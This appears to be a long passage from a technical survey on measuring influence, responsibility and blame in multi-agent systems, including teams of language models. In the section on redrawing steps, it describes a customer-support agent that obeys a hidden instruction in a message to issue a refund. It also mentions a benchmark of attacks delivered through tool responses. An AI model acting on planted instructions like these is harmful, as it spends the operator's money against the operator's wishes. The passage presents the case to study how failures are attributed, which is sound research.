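where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first distribution gives agent j's likely actions after what k actually did. The second averages j's likely actions over everything k might have done instead, in proportion to how often k does it.

For example, suppose a leading car brakes 20% of the time. The car behind brakes with probability 0.9 if the leader brakes and 0.1 if it doesn't, so its overall probability of braking is 0.26. When the leader brakes, it raises this probability to 0.9 and earns a bonus of 0.92. When it doesn't brake, it lowers the probability to 0.1 and earns 0.08. The leader's average bonus is 0.25, which is the mutual information between the two cars' actions.

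An agent that always takes the same action earns no bonus, because the average then contains only the action it took. Like Janzing and colleagues' link strength, the bonus would be zero for a sensor that always reports ice, even if that sensor determines the group's verdict.

Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus on groups of five agents that collected apples in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by letting others do the cleaning or limit their picking. In the basic version, some agents received the bonus and acted first, and the rest could see those agents' actions. The group's total reward was 190 in Cleanup and 1,073 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 under standard training. Letting agents see each other's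 actions without paying a bonus helped less.

One agent in Cleanup learned to stand still unless it was going after an apple, so its movements revealed to the others when there were apples outside their field of view. These results come from the best settings the researchers found, with five runs each. In Cleanup, the best setting also gave an extra reward to the agents being influenced, so the gain there did not come only from rewarding influence over others.

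*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the bonus is equally large whether the influence helps or harms the other agent. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could earn the bonus in uncooperative ways. They expect this to be less of a problem when agents influence each other through messages, since a listener that learns only from its own game reward can ignore unhelpful messages. In their tests, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these agents met repeatedly, so an agent that lied would have lost its influence over time. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for agents that meet only once.

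### Comparing an action with a default

Influence on other agents' actions does not show whether the group benefits. A difference reward measures this by comparing the group's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action instead:

Dₖ = r(s, a) − r(s, a with k's action replaced by the default)

The second term does not depend on what agent k does, so any change in k's action that raises its difference reward raises the group's reward by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that other agents cause, so k can tell more easily whether its own action helped.

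Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* tests such rewards on a problem close to fusing sensor readings. Each agent decides whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in an average, and the group tries to bring the average's error close to zero. Suppose three devices have errors of +3, −2 and −2. The average of all three is off by 0.33. Without the first device it would be off by 2, and without either of the others by 0.5. If the default is to leave a device out, the first device's difference reward is 1.67 and the others' are 0.17 each. The least accurate device contributes the most because its error offsets the other two.

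Choosing a default action raises the same difficulty as choosing which belief to fix, because a different default can give a different answer. Researchers call the version with a fixed default the wonderful life utility because it resembles asking how the world would have fared if, as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* puts it, the agent "had never existed". The aristocrat utility instead compares the agent's action with the average over all its possible actions. In Tumer and Wolpert's tests with 100 devices, agents that all received the group's reward struggled to learn, and agents with the aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility outperformed a simple search by a factor of up to twenty.

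Difference rewards require a way to find out what would have happened under the other action, usually a simulator. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid this with a method called COMA. They train a neural network, the critic, to predict the group's total future reward Q from the situation and everyone's current actions. The advantage of agent k's action is then

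Aₖ = Q(s, a) − Σ(a′) p(a′ | k's observations) · Q(s, a with k's action replaced by a′)

The second term is the counterfactual baseline. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 10 if a unit in a battle attacks and 4 if it retreats, with the other units' current actions held fixed. If the unit attacks with probability 0.75, the baseline is 8.5. Attacking has an advantage of 1.5, and retreating has an advantage of −4.5. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as a difference reward computed from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

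Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in four small battles in the strategy game StarCraft. It won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of the games on average. A method with the same kind of critic but a baseline not specific to each agent won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. COMA was ahead in all four battles, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in three.

COMA is of little use for ranking members by influence because an agent's advantages always average zero over its own choices. In the example, the positive and negative advantages cancel, since 0.75 × 1.5 equals 0.25 × 4.5. The advantages show which of the agent's actions were better than its usual behaviour, not how much the group depends on it. They are also only as accurate as the critic's predictions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, point out that with teams of language models, it is sometimes possible to rerun the conversation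 from the changed message instead of predicting the result.

### Following an effect through other agents

An action can change an outcome directly or by changing what others do later. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) separate these routes in *Agent-Specific Effects*. In their main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override each recommendation. The AI recommends treatment C, and the patient dies. Suppose the patient would probably have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. That could be because E is the better treatment, or only because recommending E would have led the clinician to override the AI.

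To measure the effect that passes through the clinician, the researchers combine three scenarios:

| Scenario | First recommendation | Clinician's actions | AI's later recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | C | As they happened | As they happened |
| Alternative | E | The clinician's natural responses | The AI's natural responses |
| Mixed | C | Copied from the alternative scenario | Copied from the actual scenario |

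The clinician-specific effect is the patient's chance of survival in the mixed scenario minus the actual outcome, which counts as 0 for a death. The AI's actions are the same in both scenarios, so any difference comes from the clinician.

An older approach, path-specific effects, blocks some of the causal links between the first recommendation and the outcome, and can miss indirect responses. Suppose a clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over whenever the patient's condition becomes critical. A different first treatment could change the patient's condition and therefore whether the clinician takes over, but the simplest path-specific measure would always be zero. Restoring the missing link causes the opposite error, because the measure of the effect through a clinician can then be nonzero even if that clinician never overrides the AI.

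### What the calculation assumes

Even a perfect randomised trial cannot show whether a particular patient would have survived with a different treatment. Suppose 50% of patients survive with treatment C and 60% with treatment E, and one patient dies after receiving C. If everyone who survives with C would also survive with E, then E would have saved a fifth of the patients who died, so this patient would have had a 20% chance of surviving with E. If surviving with one treatment is unrelated to surviving with the other, the chance is 60%. If E would save everyone who dies with C, it is 100%. The trial results would be the same in all three cases.

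Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore need two assumptions. The first is that the random influences on different variables are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. The second, noise monotonicity, is that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that a higher random draw never leads to a lower value, whatever the circumstances. Under these assumptions, the answer in the example is 20%.

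Data cannot refute noise monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that for any process of this kind and any choice of orders, some noise-monotonic model reproduces all the observable probabilities. They present this as a strength, since the assumption does not restrict which processes the method can describe. But the investigator therefore cannot use the data to choose the orders, and treatments have no natural order. In a simulation where the researchers knew the right order, some wrong ones caused large errors. In the sepsis simulator, five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar overall results.

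The sepsis tests used simulated patients whose treatment had failed. The researchers found 9,197 single actions by the AI or the clinician that would have given the patient at least an 80% chance of success. The clinician-specific effect of the AI's actions shrank as the clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it. At a trust level of 0.6, where 1 means complete trust, the clinician-specific effect was above 0.75 for almost 40% of the AI's actions. In those cases, an auditor who looked only at the total effect would overestimate how much better the alternative treatment was.

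### Dividing the effect among agents and states

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the whole effect of an action. In their example, a clinician accepts the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation in the tenth step, and the treatment later fails. Giving drugs that raise blood pressure instead would have led to success with a probability of 0.82. Let Y(x, z) be the expected outcome if the action is x and everyone's later actions are z. The total effect is then

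Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = [Y(old, new) − Y(old, old)] + [Y(new, new) − Y(old, new)]

The first bracket, 0.374 here, is the effect of everyone's later responses. The second, 0.446, is the effect through the patient's condition.

The two parts always add up to the total, but the split depends on which change comes first. Suppose a drug works only if the clinician also changes a later dose. The formula introduces the new dose first. That dose has no effect on its own, so the formula assigns the whole effect to the patient's condition. If the formula introduced the drug first, it would assign the whole effect to the clinician's response.

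The researchers then use the Shapley value to divide the first part among the agents so that the shares add up, which the separate agent-specific effects generally don't do. In a test with 8,728 alternative actions, the sum of those effects differed from the total by as much as 95%.

However, the method gives no credit to an agent that works only through others. In another experiment, a language model directed two simulated robots that delivered objects. When the researchers forced one robot to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model sent that robot to a different destination. The robot received all the credit for the effect of these later actions and the language model received none, because the model could not move anything itself. The method is therefore unsuitable for measuring how much a manager or a fusion centre matters, whereas the influence score does count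 effects that pass through other agents.

The method divides the second part differently. Each state of the patient gets a share in proportion to how much randomness in that state and in the agents' choices at that point contributes to the uncertainty about the effect. In the sepsis example, the state in step 13 gets nearly all of this part. The shares show which moments an investigator would need to know more about to predict the effect, which are not necessarily the moments when the treatment did the most good. If nothing in the process is random, the method cannot divide this part.

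### When no single change matters

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. If any one voter had chosen the other candidate, the same candidate would still have won, 10 to 1. Measuring each voter's effect by changing only that voter's vote therefore gives zero for everyone, although the voters together decided the election.

Groups that pool beliefs have the same problem. Suppose sensors A and B in the three-agent example are both stuck and always report a belief of 0.1 in the truth. The group's belief in the truth settles at 0.11. Repairing A alone would raise it only to 0.15, and repairing B alone only to 0.13, so the verdict would still be wrong either way. An investigator who tests one repair at a time could conclude that neither sensor is to blame, but repairing both would make the group certain of the truth.

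Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by allowing other changes first. Let k be the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on the agent. The agent's degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k)

It is zero if no set of permitted changes makes the outcome depend on the agent.

In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch to make the result 6–5, where one more switch would reverse it. So k is 5, and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six votes for the winner is already critical, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. The five who voted for the loser have none. The two stuck sensors each have a responsibility of 1/2, because each becomes critical once the other is repaired.

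Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. They total about 1.8 in the 11–0 election and 6 in the 6–5 election. They also differ from voting power because they depend on how people actually voted. Before anyone votes, each of the eleven voters has the same Banzhaf probability of being pivotal, about 0.25. In the weighted vote among A, B and C, if all three vote yes, A has a responsibility of 1 because the proposal fails without A's vote. B and C have 1/2 each because either becomes critical if the other switches to no.

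Chockler and Halpern also suggest using responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults. A component with a responsibility of 1 for the system's success is a single point of failure. If three components could each do the job alone, each has a responsibility of 1/3, and the system can survive the loss of any two. The calculation can be very hard for large systems because the number of possible sets of changes grows quickly.

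### Average influence and the cause of one event

The influence score describes how a group would behave in the long run, averaged over the observations its members might make, whereas actual causation concerns one event that has already happened. Agent A's uniform-belief score is 0.43 whether or not its sensor has ever failed. If the group makes a mistake on a day when A is working normally and B is stuck, A's high score is no evidence that A caused the mistake.

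An agent with a tiny score can also be the cause of the group's decision. For example, one of the hundred weak sensors could reverse the expected verdict with an extreme report. To identify that sensor as the cause, an investigator would need the record of what it reported.

Even with a full record, it can be hard to say what caused an event. Chockler and Halpern discuss a well-known case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw is not a cause under a simple test of what would have happened otherwise.

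Their definition, which Halpern developed with Pearl, lets the investigator test a throw under changed circumstances. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. The same argument would make Billy's throw a cause, so the definition also requires that the throw still produce the outcome under the changed circumstances when any combination of intermediate events is set back to what actually happened. Billy's throw fails this test because his rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit, the bottle would be intact.

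This works only if the model records whose rock hit the bottle. In a simpler model with only the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws are causes. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the situation better instead of about the meaning of "cause". For a group of sensors, the investigator therefore needs to record the order in which reports arrived and which of them the fusion centre used, as well as what each sensor reported.

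Suzy's responsibility depends on the details too. In the fuller model, it is 1 if the investigator may suppose that Billy throws and misses, because nothing else has to change from what happened. But Billy never misses in this story. If the investigator rules that supposition out, they have to suppose instead that Billy doesn't throw. That is one change, so Suzy's responsibility is 1/2.

### What blame adds

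Responsibility in this sense depends only on what happened and how the world works. Blame also depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, using the probabilities that the agent assigned to different situations before acting:

blame = Σ (probability of a situation) × (responsibility in that situation)

They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows which one. After they all fire, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each had a one in ten chance of having the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

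The agent's actual beliefs may be the wrong standard for judging blame. In another of their examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The degree of blame is zero given what the doctor believed. But if the danger is well documented, a court may decide that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high given the beliefs the doctor should have had.

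The same calculation applies to the people who run a group of sensors. Suppose an operator skips a check of sensor A, believing there is a 5% chance that only A is stuck and a 5% chance that A and B both are. Skipping the check has a responsibility of 1 for a wrong verdict in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so the operator's degree of blame is 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. If maintenance records that the operator should have read showed a 40% chance of each, the degree of blame is 0.6. Agent A's influence score is the same with either set of probabilities.

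Blame can also depend on whether a person could have foreseen how others would respond. In the sepsis example, the AI's later responses account for 26.5% of the total effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who has never worked with that version of the AI might not be expected to predict those responses, in which case the clinician would receive only 73.5% of the blame.

Chockler and Halpern do not claim that these numbers settle moral questions, because their definitions leave out intentions and available alternatives. They consider US president Harry Truman partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but write that judging his decision morally also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have followed. A's score is high partly because the fusion centre gives A half the total weight. Whether the designers were wrong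 to choose that weight likewise depends on what they knew about the sensors and which other weights they could have chosen.

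## Teams of language models

Language models can work as a team by debating a question, voting on an answer or passing a task from one member to the next. Their operator can save the conversation, change one part of it and run the rest again, which is impossible with a group of people. But the influence score does not apply directly to these teams, because it requires an investigator to set an agent's belief, and a language model has no single belief variable to set.

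### What a language model has instead of a belief

In the EPFL model, an agent's belief summarises everything the agent has seen. The other agents receive only this belief, and they give it the same weight whatever it contains. A language model instead writes a message, usually with an answer, some reasoning and signs of how confident it is. The written reasoning may misrepresent the computation behind the answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) therefore makes each agent answer immediately after reading its peers' messages, before it writes any reasoning of its own, and examines the peers' answers separately from their arguments.

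An investigator can also ask agents for probabilities and treat those as their beliefs. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) does this for teams answering multiple-choice questions in a one-way ring. In each round, an agent sees the question, its own last answer and the last answer of the agent before it. The probability of the right answer rose above the highest value that any agent had started with, which averaging alone cannot produce. In the EPFL model, new observations can push the group beyond its starting beliefs, but these agents received nothing new except each other's answers, so the rise did not come from the independent evidence that the formulas assume.

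Another difficulty is that the weights agents give each other may not stay fixed. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) model deliberation as agents averaging each other's opinions while staying partly attached to their own first ones. They find that the agents' influence and stubbornness change with the input. They also examine how an agent's influence relates to its confidence, how confident it seems to the others, and how far it agrees with them at the start. If apparent confidence affects influence, fixing an agent's report at even odds may also lead the others to give it less weight, whereas the EPFL formulas keep that weight the same.

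A diagram of who reads whose messages does not show how much weight each agent has in the group's decision. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) separates this visible exposure from realised influence, which is how much each agent shapes another's belief. The distribution of influence affects the team's accuracy. If ten agents start with equally good, independent estimates and contribute equally to the final average, its variance is a tenth of a single agent's. If one agent supplies half of the average and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is 0.28 of a single agent's, so the team is only as accurate as three or four equal contributors.

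Simple averaging describes some teams well. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), the opinions of identical agents followed it almost perfectly. But when the researchers allowed for attachment to initial opinions, the estimated weight that agents gave themselves fell from about a third to a fifth. An influence score calculated from such weights would therefore depend on the model the investigator fitted.

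### Four substitutes for fixing a belief

| What the investigator does | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Shows the others a fixed answer or probability | The agent's arguments disappear |
| Replaces the agent's whole message | The style, reasoning and apparent confidence |
| Instructs the agent to hold a position | The agent writes new arguments each round, and may not obey |
| Stores a belief outside the model and has the model put it into words | The wording, or the others' reading of it, may distort the belief |

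Showing an agent only a peer's answer is the closest match to the original intervention, and that alone can change the agent's answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) first asked agents to reconsider without seeing any peer's response. Some agents change their answers merely because they are asked again, and a test without this control would count some of those changes as influence. In 29.3% of the cases that were stable in this control, agents switched to a peer's answer when shown nothing else from that peer.

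An investigator who replaces an agent's message has to keep the original sender's name on it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe an experiment that placed the same wrong claims either in a model's own reasoning or in text attributed to a user, a tool or a memory. Changing only the attribution made models explicitly correct the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

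Instructions may affect what an agent writes more than which answer it holds. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), instructions about tone changed how much agreement the members expressed, but members switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. Over a whole debate, they kept their initial option in at least 92% of comparisons. If an agent would have kept its answer anyway, ordering it to do so has little effect on that answer, and any difference in the group's result may come from the agent's more forceful wording.

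*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to giving a model a belief variable. Each agent has an explicit belief and an adjustable level of stubbornness. In one test, stubborn camps held the two extremes and more flexible agents stood between them. The theory's formula explained 93% to 99% of the variation in final beliefs, but only when agents forgot some old information. In another test, all agents were flexible and their average starting belief was 0.50, so they should have agreed on about that value. Teams of GPT-5.4 did, and GPT-5.4-mini settled at 0.44, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled at 0.15 and Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. In teams of the last two models, agents consistently misread their teammates' positions in one direction, and the errors accumulated.

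### Why Kayaalp and Sayed gave up their tests

Kayaalp and Sayed left controlled tests with language models for future work because of the models' biases, but they don't say which models they tried or what the biases were.

The misreading in the belief-layer experiment shows how a bias could distort the test. If a team drifts from 0.50 to 0.01 without any intervention, fixing one member's belief at zero can lower the result by at most 0.01, while fixing it at one could raise the result by up to 0.99. The measured influence would then depend mostly on whether the investigator fixed the belief in the direction of the drift or against it.

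Models can also agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) finds that groups of agents given beliefs based on those of real participants reached more consensus than the participants did. When agents changed their answers, they tended to move towards the logically correct answer rather than the majority's. This may help a team solve a problem, but it makes the agents poor stand-ins for the social media users whose influence Kayaalp and Sayed wanted to estimate.

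These biases are a problem for testing whether the EPFL formulas predict the result. They matter less to someone who only wants to know which member influences a particular team. The team has the same biases with and without the intervention, so they are part of the behaviour under study.

### Members that never change their answer

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) measured what happens when up to a tenth of a population of language models is stubborn. The stubborn agents moved the population's final average opinion by at most 0.15, but they often prevented agreement.

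| Model | Runs ending in consensus, no stubborn agents | Runs ending in consensus, 10% stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 100% | 83.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-2 | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| A model with 3 billion parameters | 90.7% | 16.7% |
| Mistral | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama | 100% | 0% |

These agents would appear unimportant under an influence measure based on the average opinion, even though they eliminated consensus with Llama. The experiment also measures only the joint influence of all the stubborn agents, not the influence of any one of them.

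The results contrast with the finding by Abedini and colleagues that one stubborn agent can take over a team's shared opinion. In their theory, the agent doesn't need much competence or a good reputation. But the theory assumes that agents move somewhere between the opinions they hear. According to *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, language models often don't do this, so a stubborn agent can disrupt the group without persuading it.

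The effect of fixing one member's answer also depends on what the other members already think. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents solving logic problems ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time if they started in a correct majority, whatever the model. Agents facing an incorrect majority did much worse if the model was weak. Averaging over many questions can therefore hide the fact that one member stuck on a wrong answer may have almost no effect when the others agree on the right one, but may decide the result when they are divided.

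Small experiments are also inconclusive. Suppose a team answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in ordinary runs, and 60 of another 100 with one member's answer fixed. The drop is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points in each direction, so the member may have had no influence. With 1,000 questions in each condition, the margin is about 4 points. Using the same questions in both conditions usually narrows it further.

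### Redrawing one step

After an agent fails at a task, an investigator can ask which step of the run was responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The step responsible is the one where the agent decided on the refund, not the next one, where it issued the refund.

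Shah's method treats the run as a causal model, with each action depending on the instructions and messages that came before it. It works as follows:

1. Record everything the agent could see at each step.
2. Choose a step and keep all earlier actions as they happened.
3. Have the same model choose again at that step, and let the run continue to the end.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare how often the outcome is bad with what happened in the original run.

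The investigator can also force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. Forcing an agent to send the same message on each of its turns would be the closest equivalent to permanently fixing its belief.

Redrawing a step also redraws every random choice after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter because a more important later decision may turn out better when redrawn. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose estimated effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero.

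The selected step can depend on the number of repetitions. Suppose that redrawing a late step prevents the failure 10% of the time. With 20 repetitions and a standard bootstrap interval, at least four redraws must prevent the failure for the interval to exclude zero, so the method would miss the step about 87% of the time. It would then select an earlier step or none. With 100 repetitions, it would miss the step less than 1% of the time.

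Failures with two necessary causes need another approach. Shah tested a simulated run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures correspond to each step going wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step, and therefore also the second, lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.3. These two effects add up to 1.61, more than the 0.91 effect of redrawing both steps, and the rule of the latest step would attribute the failure only to the second step. Shah therefore also estimated a Shapley value for each step, getting 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 for both.

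Shah tested the method only on two simulated causal models, where the causes are known. The results confirm that the calculation works in such cases, but they don't show how well the method identifies causes in real conversations.

### Varying one message with the history fixed

Chen and colleagues measure the value of each message in a team by rerunning the task. They return to the moment before an agent wrote a message, have the agent write several alternatives, and let the rest of the team finish the task from each one. The credit for a message is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives. Every alternative follows the same history, so differences in the earlier conversation cannot affect the comparison.

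The method requires the record to contain everything that affects the rest of the run, which is why Chen and colleagues say that "the trace is the state". The record must include tool results, stored memories and decisions about who speaks next. Truly random components can be drawn again, though this adds noise. If anything else outside the record affects the outcome, such as a website that has since changed, the guarantee no longer holds.

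Chen and colleagues also explain why deleting an agent gives a biased estimate of its message's value. Suppose a planner writes one of two plans, equally often. The team succeeds 80% of the time with one and 60% with the other, so relative to the average of 70%, the plans are worth +10 and −10 percentage points. If the planner's message is blank, the next agent receives an input it would not normally see, and the team succeeds only 30% of the time. Measured against the blank message, the plans are worth +50 and +30 points. The better plan still ranks higher, but both values are 40 points too high, and more reruns will not correct this. For another agent, the error may be 5 points, so comparisons between agents can be wrong.

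Deletion instead measures how much the team depends on having a planner at all. Chen and colleagues' credits cannot measure this because, like the advantages in COMA, they average out to zero over an agent's usual messages. An agent that always writes the same essential message therefore gets no credit for it.

The researchers tested their method on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In a team of two, one agent wrote a plan and the other solved the problem. Ranking alternative messages using four reruns of each gave a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on sixteen separate reruns. Two rankings based on sixteen reruns correlated at 0.73, so four reruns matched the sixteen-rerun ranking nearly as well as another sixteen did. A model trained to predict the results from the same data reached a correlation of only 0.29.

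Longer chains were harder to assess. With four alternatives and four reruns of each, the rankings of the first agent's messages from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.64 in the team of two, but 0.01 in a chain of ten. The noise roughly doubled in the long chain, and the first agent made little difference to the result, so the variance in its messages' true values fell from 0.077 to 0.003.

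Measuring such small effects takes a lot of computation. Applying the same procedure to every step of a ten-message chain would take 760 new messages. A short chain needs far fewer, because only the agents after the changed message have to run again. During training, the method used 37% fewer tokens than a standard approach that learns to predict the value of each step.

### Credit when agents build on each other's work

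Jiang and colleagues calculate each agent's contribution from a single conversation instead of rerunning the team, because removing one agent changes what the later ones read. They start with the parts of the final output that earn points and trace each one back to the earlier statements that support it. A language model classifies each statement as new, a repeat of an earlier one or a combination of several. They then find the smallest sets of agents whose statements are enough to support the output, and divide the credit using the Shapley value.

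In one example, agent B finds a key piece of evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E uses B's original to produce the answer. Two other agents add background and a summary that the answer doesn't need. B's and E's contributions are enough to produce the answer, so they each get half the credit and C gets none. If B and C had instead each found the evidence independently, and E could have used either version, E would get two thirds of the credit and B and C would get one sixth each.

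In a medical question-answering team of three agents, the method needed 85.7% fewer calls to a language model than a full Shapley calculation, the same reduction as running one team instead of all seven possible subgroups. Its ranking correlated at 0.81 with the ranking from the full calculation. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the order of messages doesn't matter and the conversation reveals all the relevant dependencies. Many teams whose agents build on each other's work will not meet these conditions.

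The method identifies the agents whose content reached the answer, but these may not be the agents that could change it. Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little content but caused large losses when they failed. An agent that only checks the others' work might prevent an error without adding any statement to the answer. The result also depends on how the language model interprets the conversation. Different models produced different maps of the dependencies, although the final shares were similar.

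### Finding the error that caused a failure

Companies that run teams of language models may need to know which agent to fix after a failure. The Who&When benchmark, introduced in 2025, tests whether a method can identify that agent from the record of a failed run. The correct answer is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The benchmark has 58 records from a hand-built team and 126 from automatically designed teams.

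*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that reconstructs how information passed between steps, selects up to four suspicious steps and asks a language model whether correcting each would have prevented the failure. The paper compares EMFA with several other methods, including CHIEF, a similar method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the percentage of records for which each method found the right agent and the exact step.

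| Method | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Giving a model the whole record | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| CHIEF, according to Liao and colleagues | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| CHIEF, according to Wang and colleagues | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

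These methods find the agent much more often than the exact step, but their accuracy on steps is clearly better than the roughly 14% that Shah reports as the best. It is uncertain which method is ahead. Liao and colleagues claim the best results for steps on both sets of records, but by Wang and colleagues' own figures, CHIEF beats EMFA on three of the four measures. EMFA leads only on the hand-built team's steps, by two records out of 58. Its main results come from GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Newer models may do better, although the three that Liao and colleagues tried did worse.

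The benchmark's definition of the cause can also conflict with Shah's. In the simulated run that fails only if two steps both go wrong, correcting either one prevents the failure. Who&When would select the earliest such step as the cause, while Shah's rule would select the latest. If either mistake alone were enough to cause the failure, correcting only one would not prevent it, and no step would meet the benchmark's criterion. Research on actual causes deals with the same problem by allowing other changes before testing whether a step is a cause.

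### Imagining a correction and running it

The criterion depends on what would have happened after a correction. EMFA has a language model judge the likely result rather than making the correction. AgentLocate, from *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026), does the same, and then has several other models review the first model's answer. The benchmark's correct answers are also judgements, made by experts. A high score therefore means that a method agrees with the experts about the cause, and both could be wrong about what a correction would have done.

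Rerunning the task with the correction tests the claim, but Xia and colleagues argue that the results can be unstable, because changing one step often changes everything the later agents read and do. That instability comes partly from the team itself. If the same correction rescues the run only 40% of the time, repeated runs are needed to find this out, since a single imagined outcome can't show it. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks reruns as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed, above both tracing the flow of information and looking for indirect signs of progress.

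Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the moment before the failure, change only that part of the history and let the same agent continue. They could instead use a method that others have checked against such experiments. Researchers should also measure whether a restored run behaves like the original when nothing has changed.

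Pakhomov and Nijkamp begin by showing how finished records can mislead. In a safety benchmark, 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered the attack through responses from online services, so the fact that 84.9% of successful attacks came this way doesn't show that these responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and the unsafe behaviour, the researchers could not tell whether the route made any difference.

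The second concerns restoring a run. The researchers saved twelve simulated tasks at two points each and continued five copies from each point, with tools that sometimes failed at random. The copies differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed this error, because copies of the same point always agreed. The saved copies did not include the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers added it, every copy matched the original.

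The evidence supports checking reruns carefully, but it supports the whole standard less strongly. The restored runs always received the same final grade as the original, and no language model took part in the experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that neither measurement applies their standard. The measurements also don't show how often a judge model's imagined corrections are wrong. The benchmark Who&When Pro could help answer this, since its 12,326 correct answers come from runs in which the researchers inserted an error, though inserted errors may be easier to find than the ones agents make on their own.

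### Randomness and cost

Even a perfectly restored conversation may continue differently, because language models choose their words partly at random. Fixing the random seed does not always prevent this. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model on another company's servers, the replies differed in all four comparisons. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated requests produced the same reply as before. Researchers who use commercial models therefore usually have to compare many runs with and without the change.

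Rerunning every step quickly becomes expensive. The longest records from the hand-built team in Who&When have 130 steps, so rerunning each step 20 times would take 2,600 partial runs. Having a judge model pick candidate steps and rerunning only those would save money. Rerunning EMFA's four candidates 20 times each would take 80 partial runs. This works only if the decisive step is among the four, and Liao and colleagues report how often EMFA's final choice is right, but not how often its shortlist contains that step. Some steps also can't be repeated safely. An agent that issues real refunds would issue another one in every rerun, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools.
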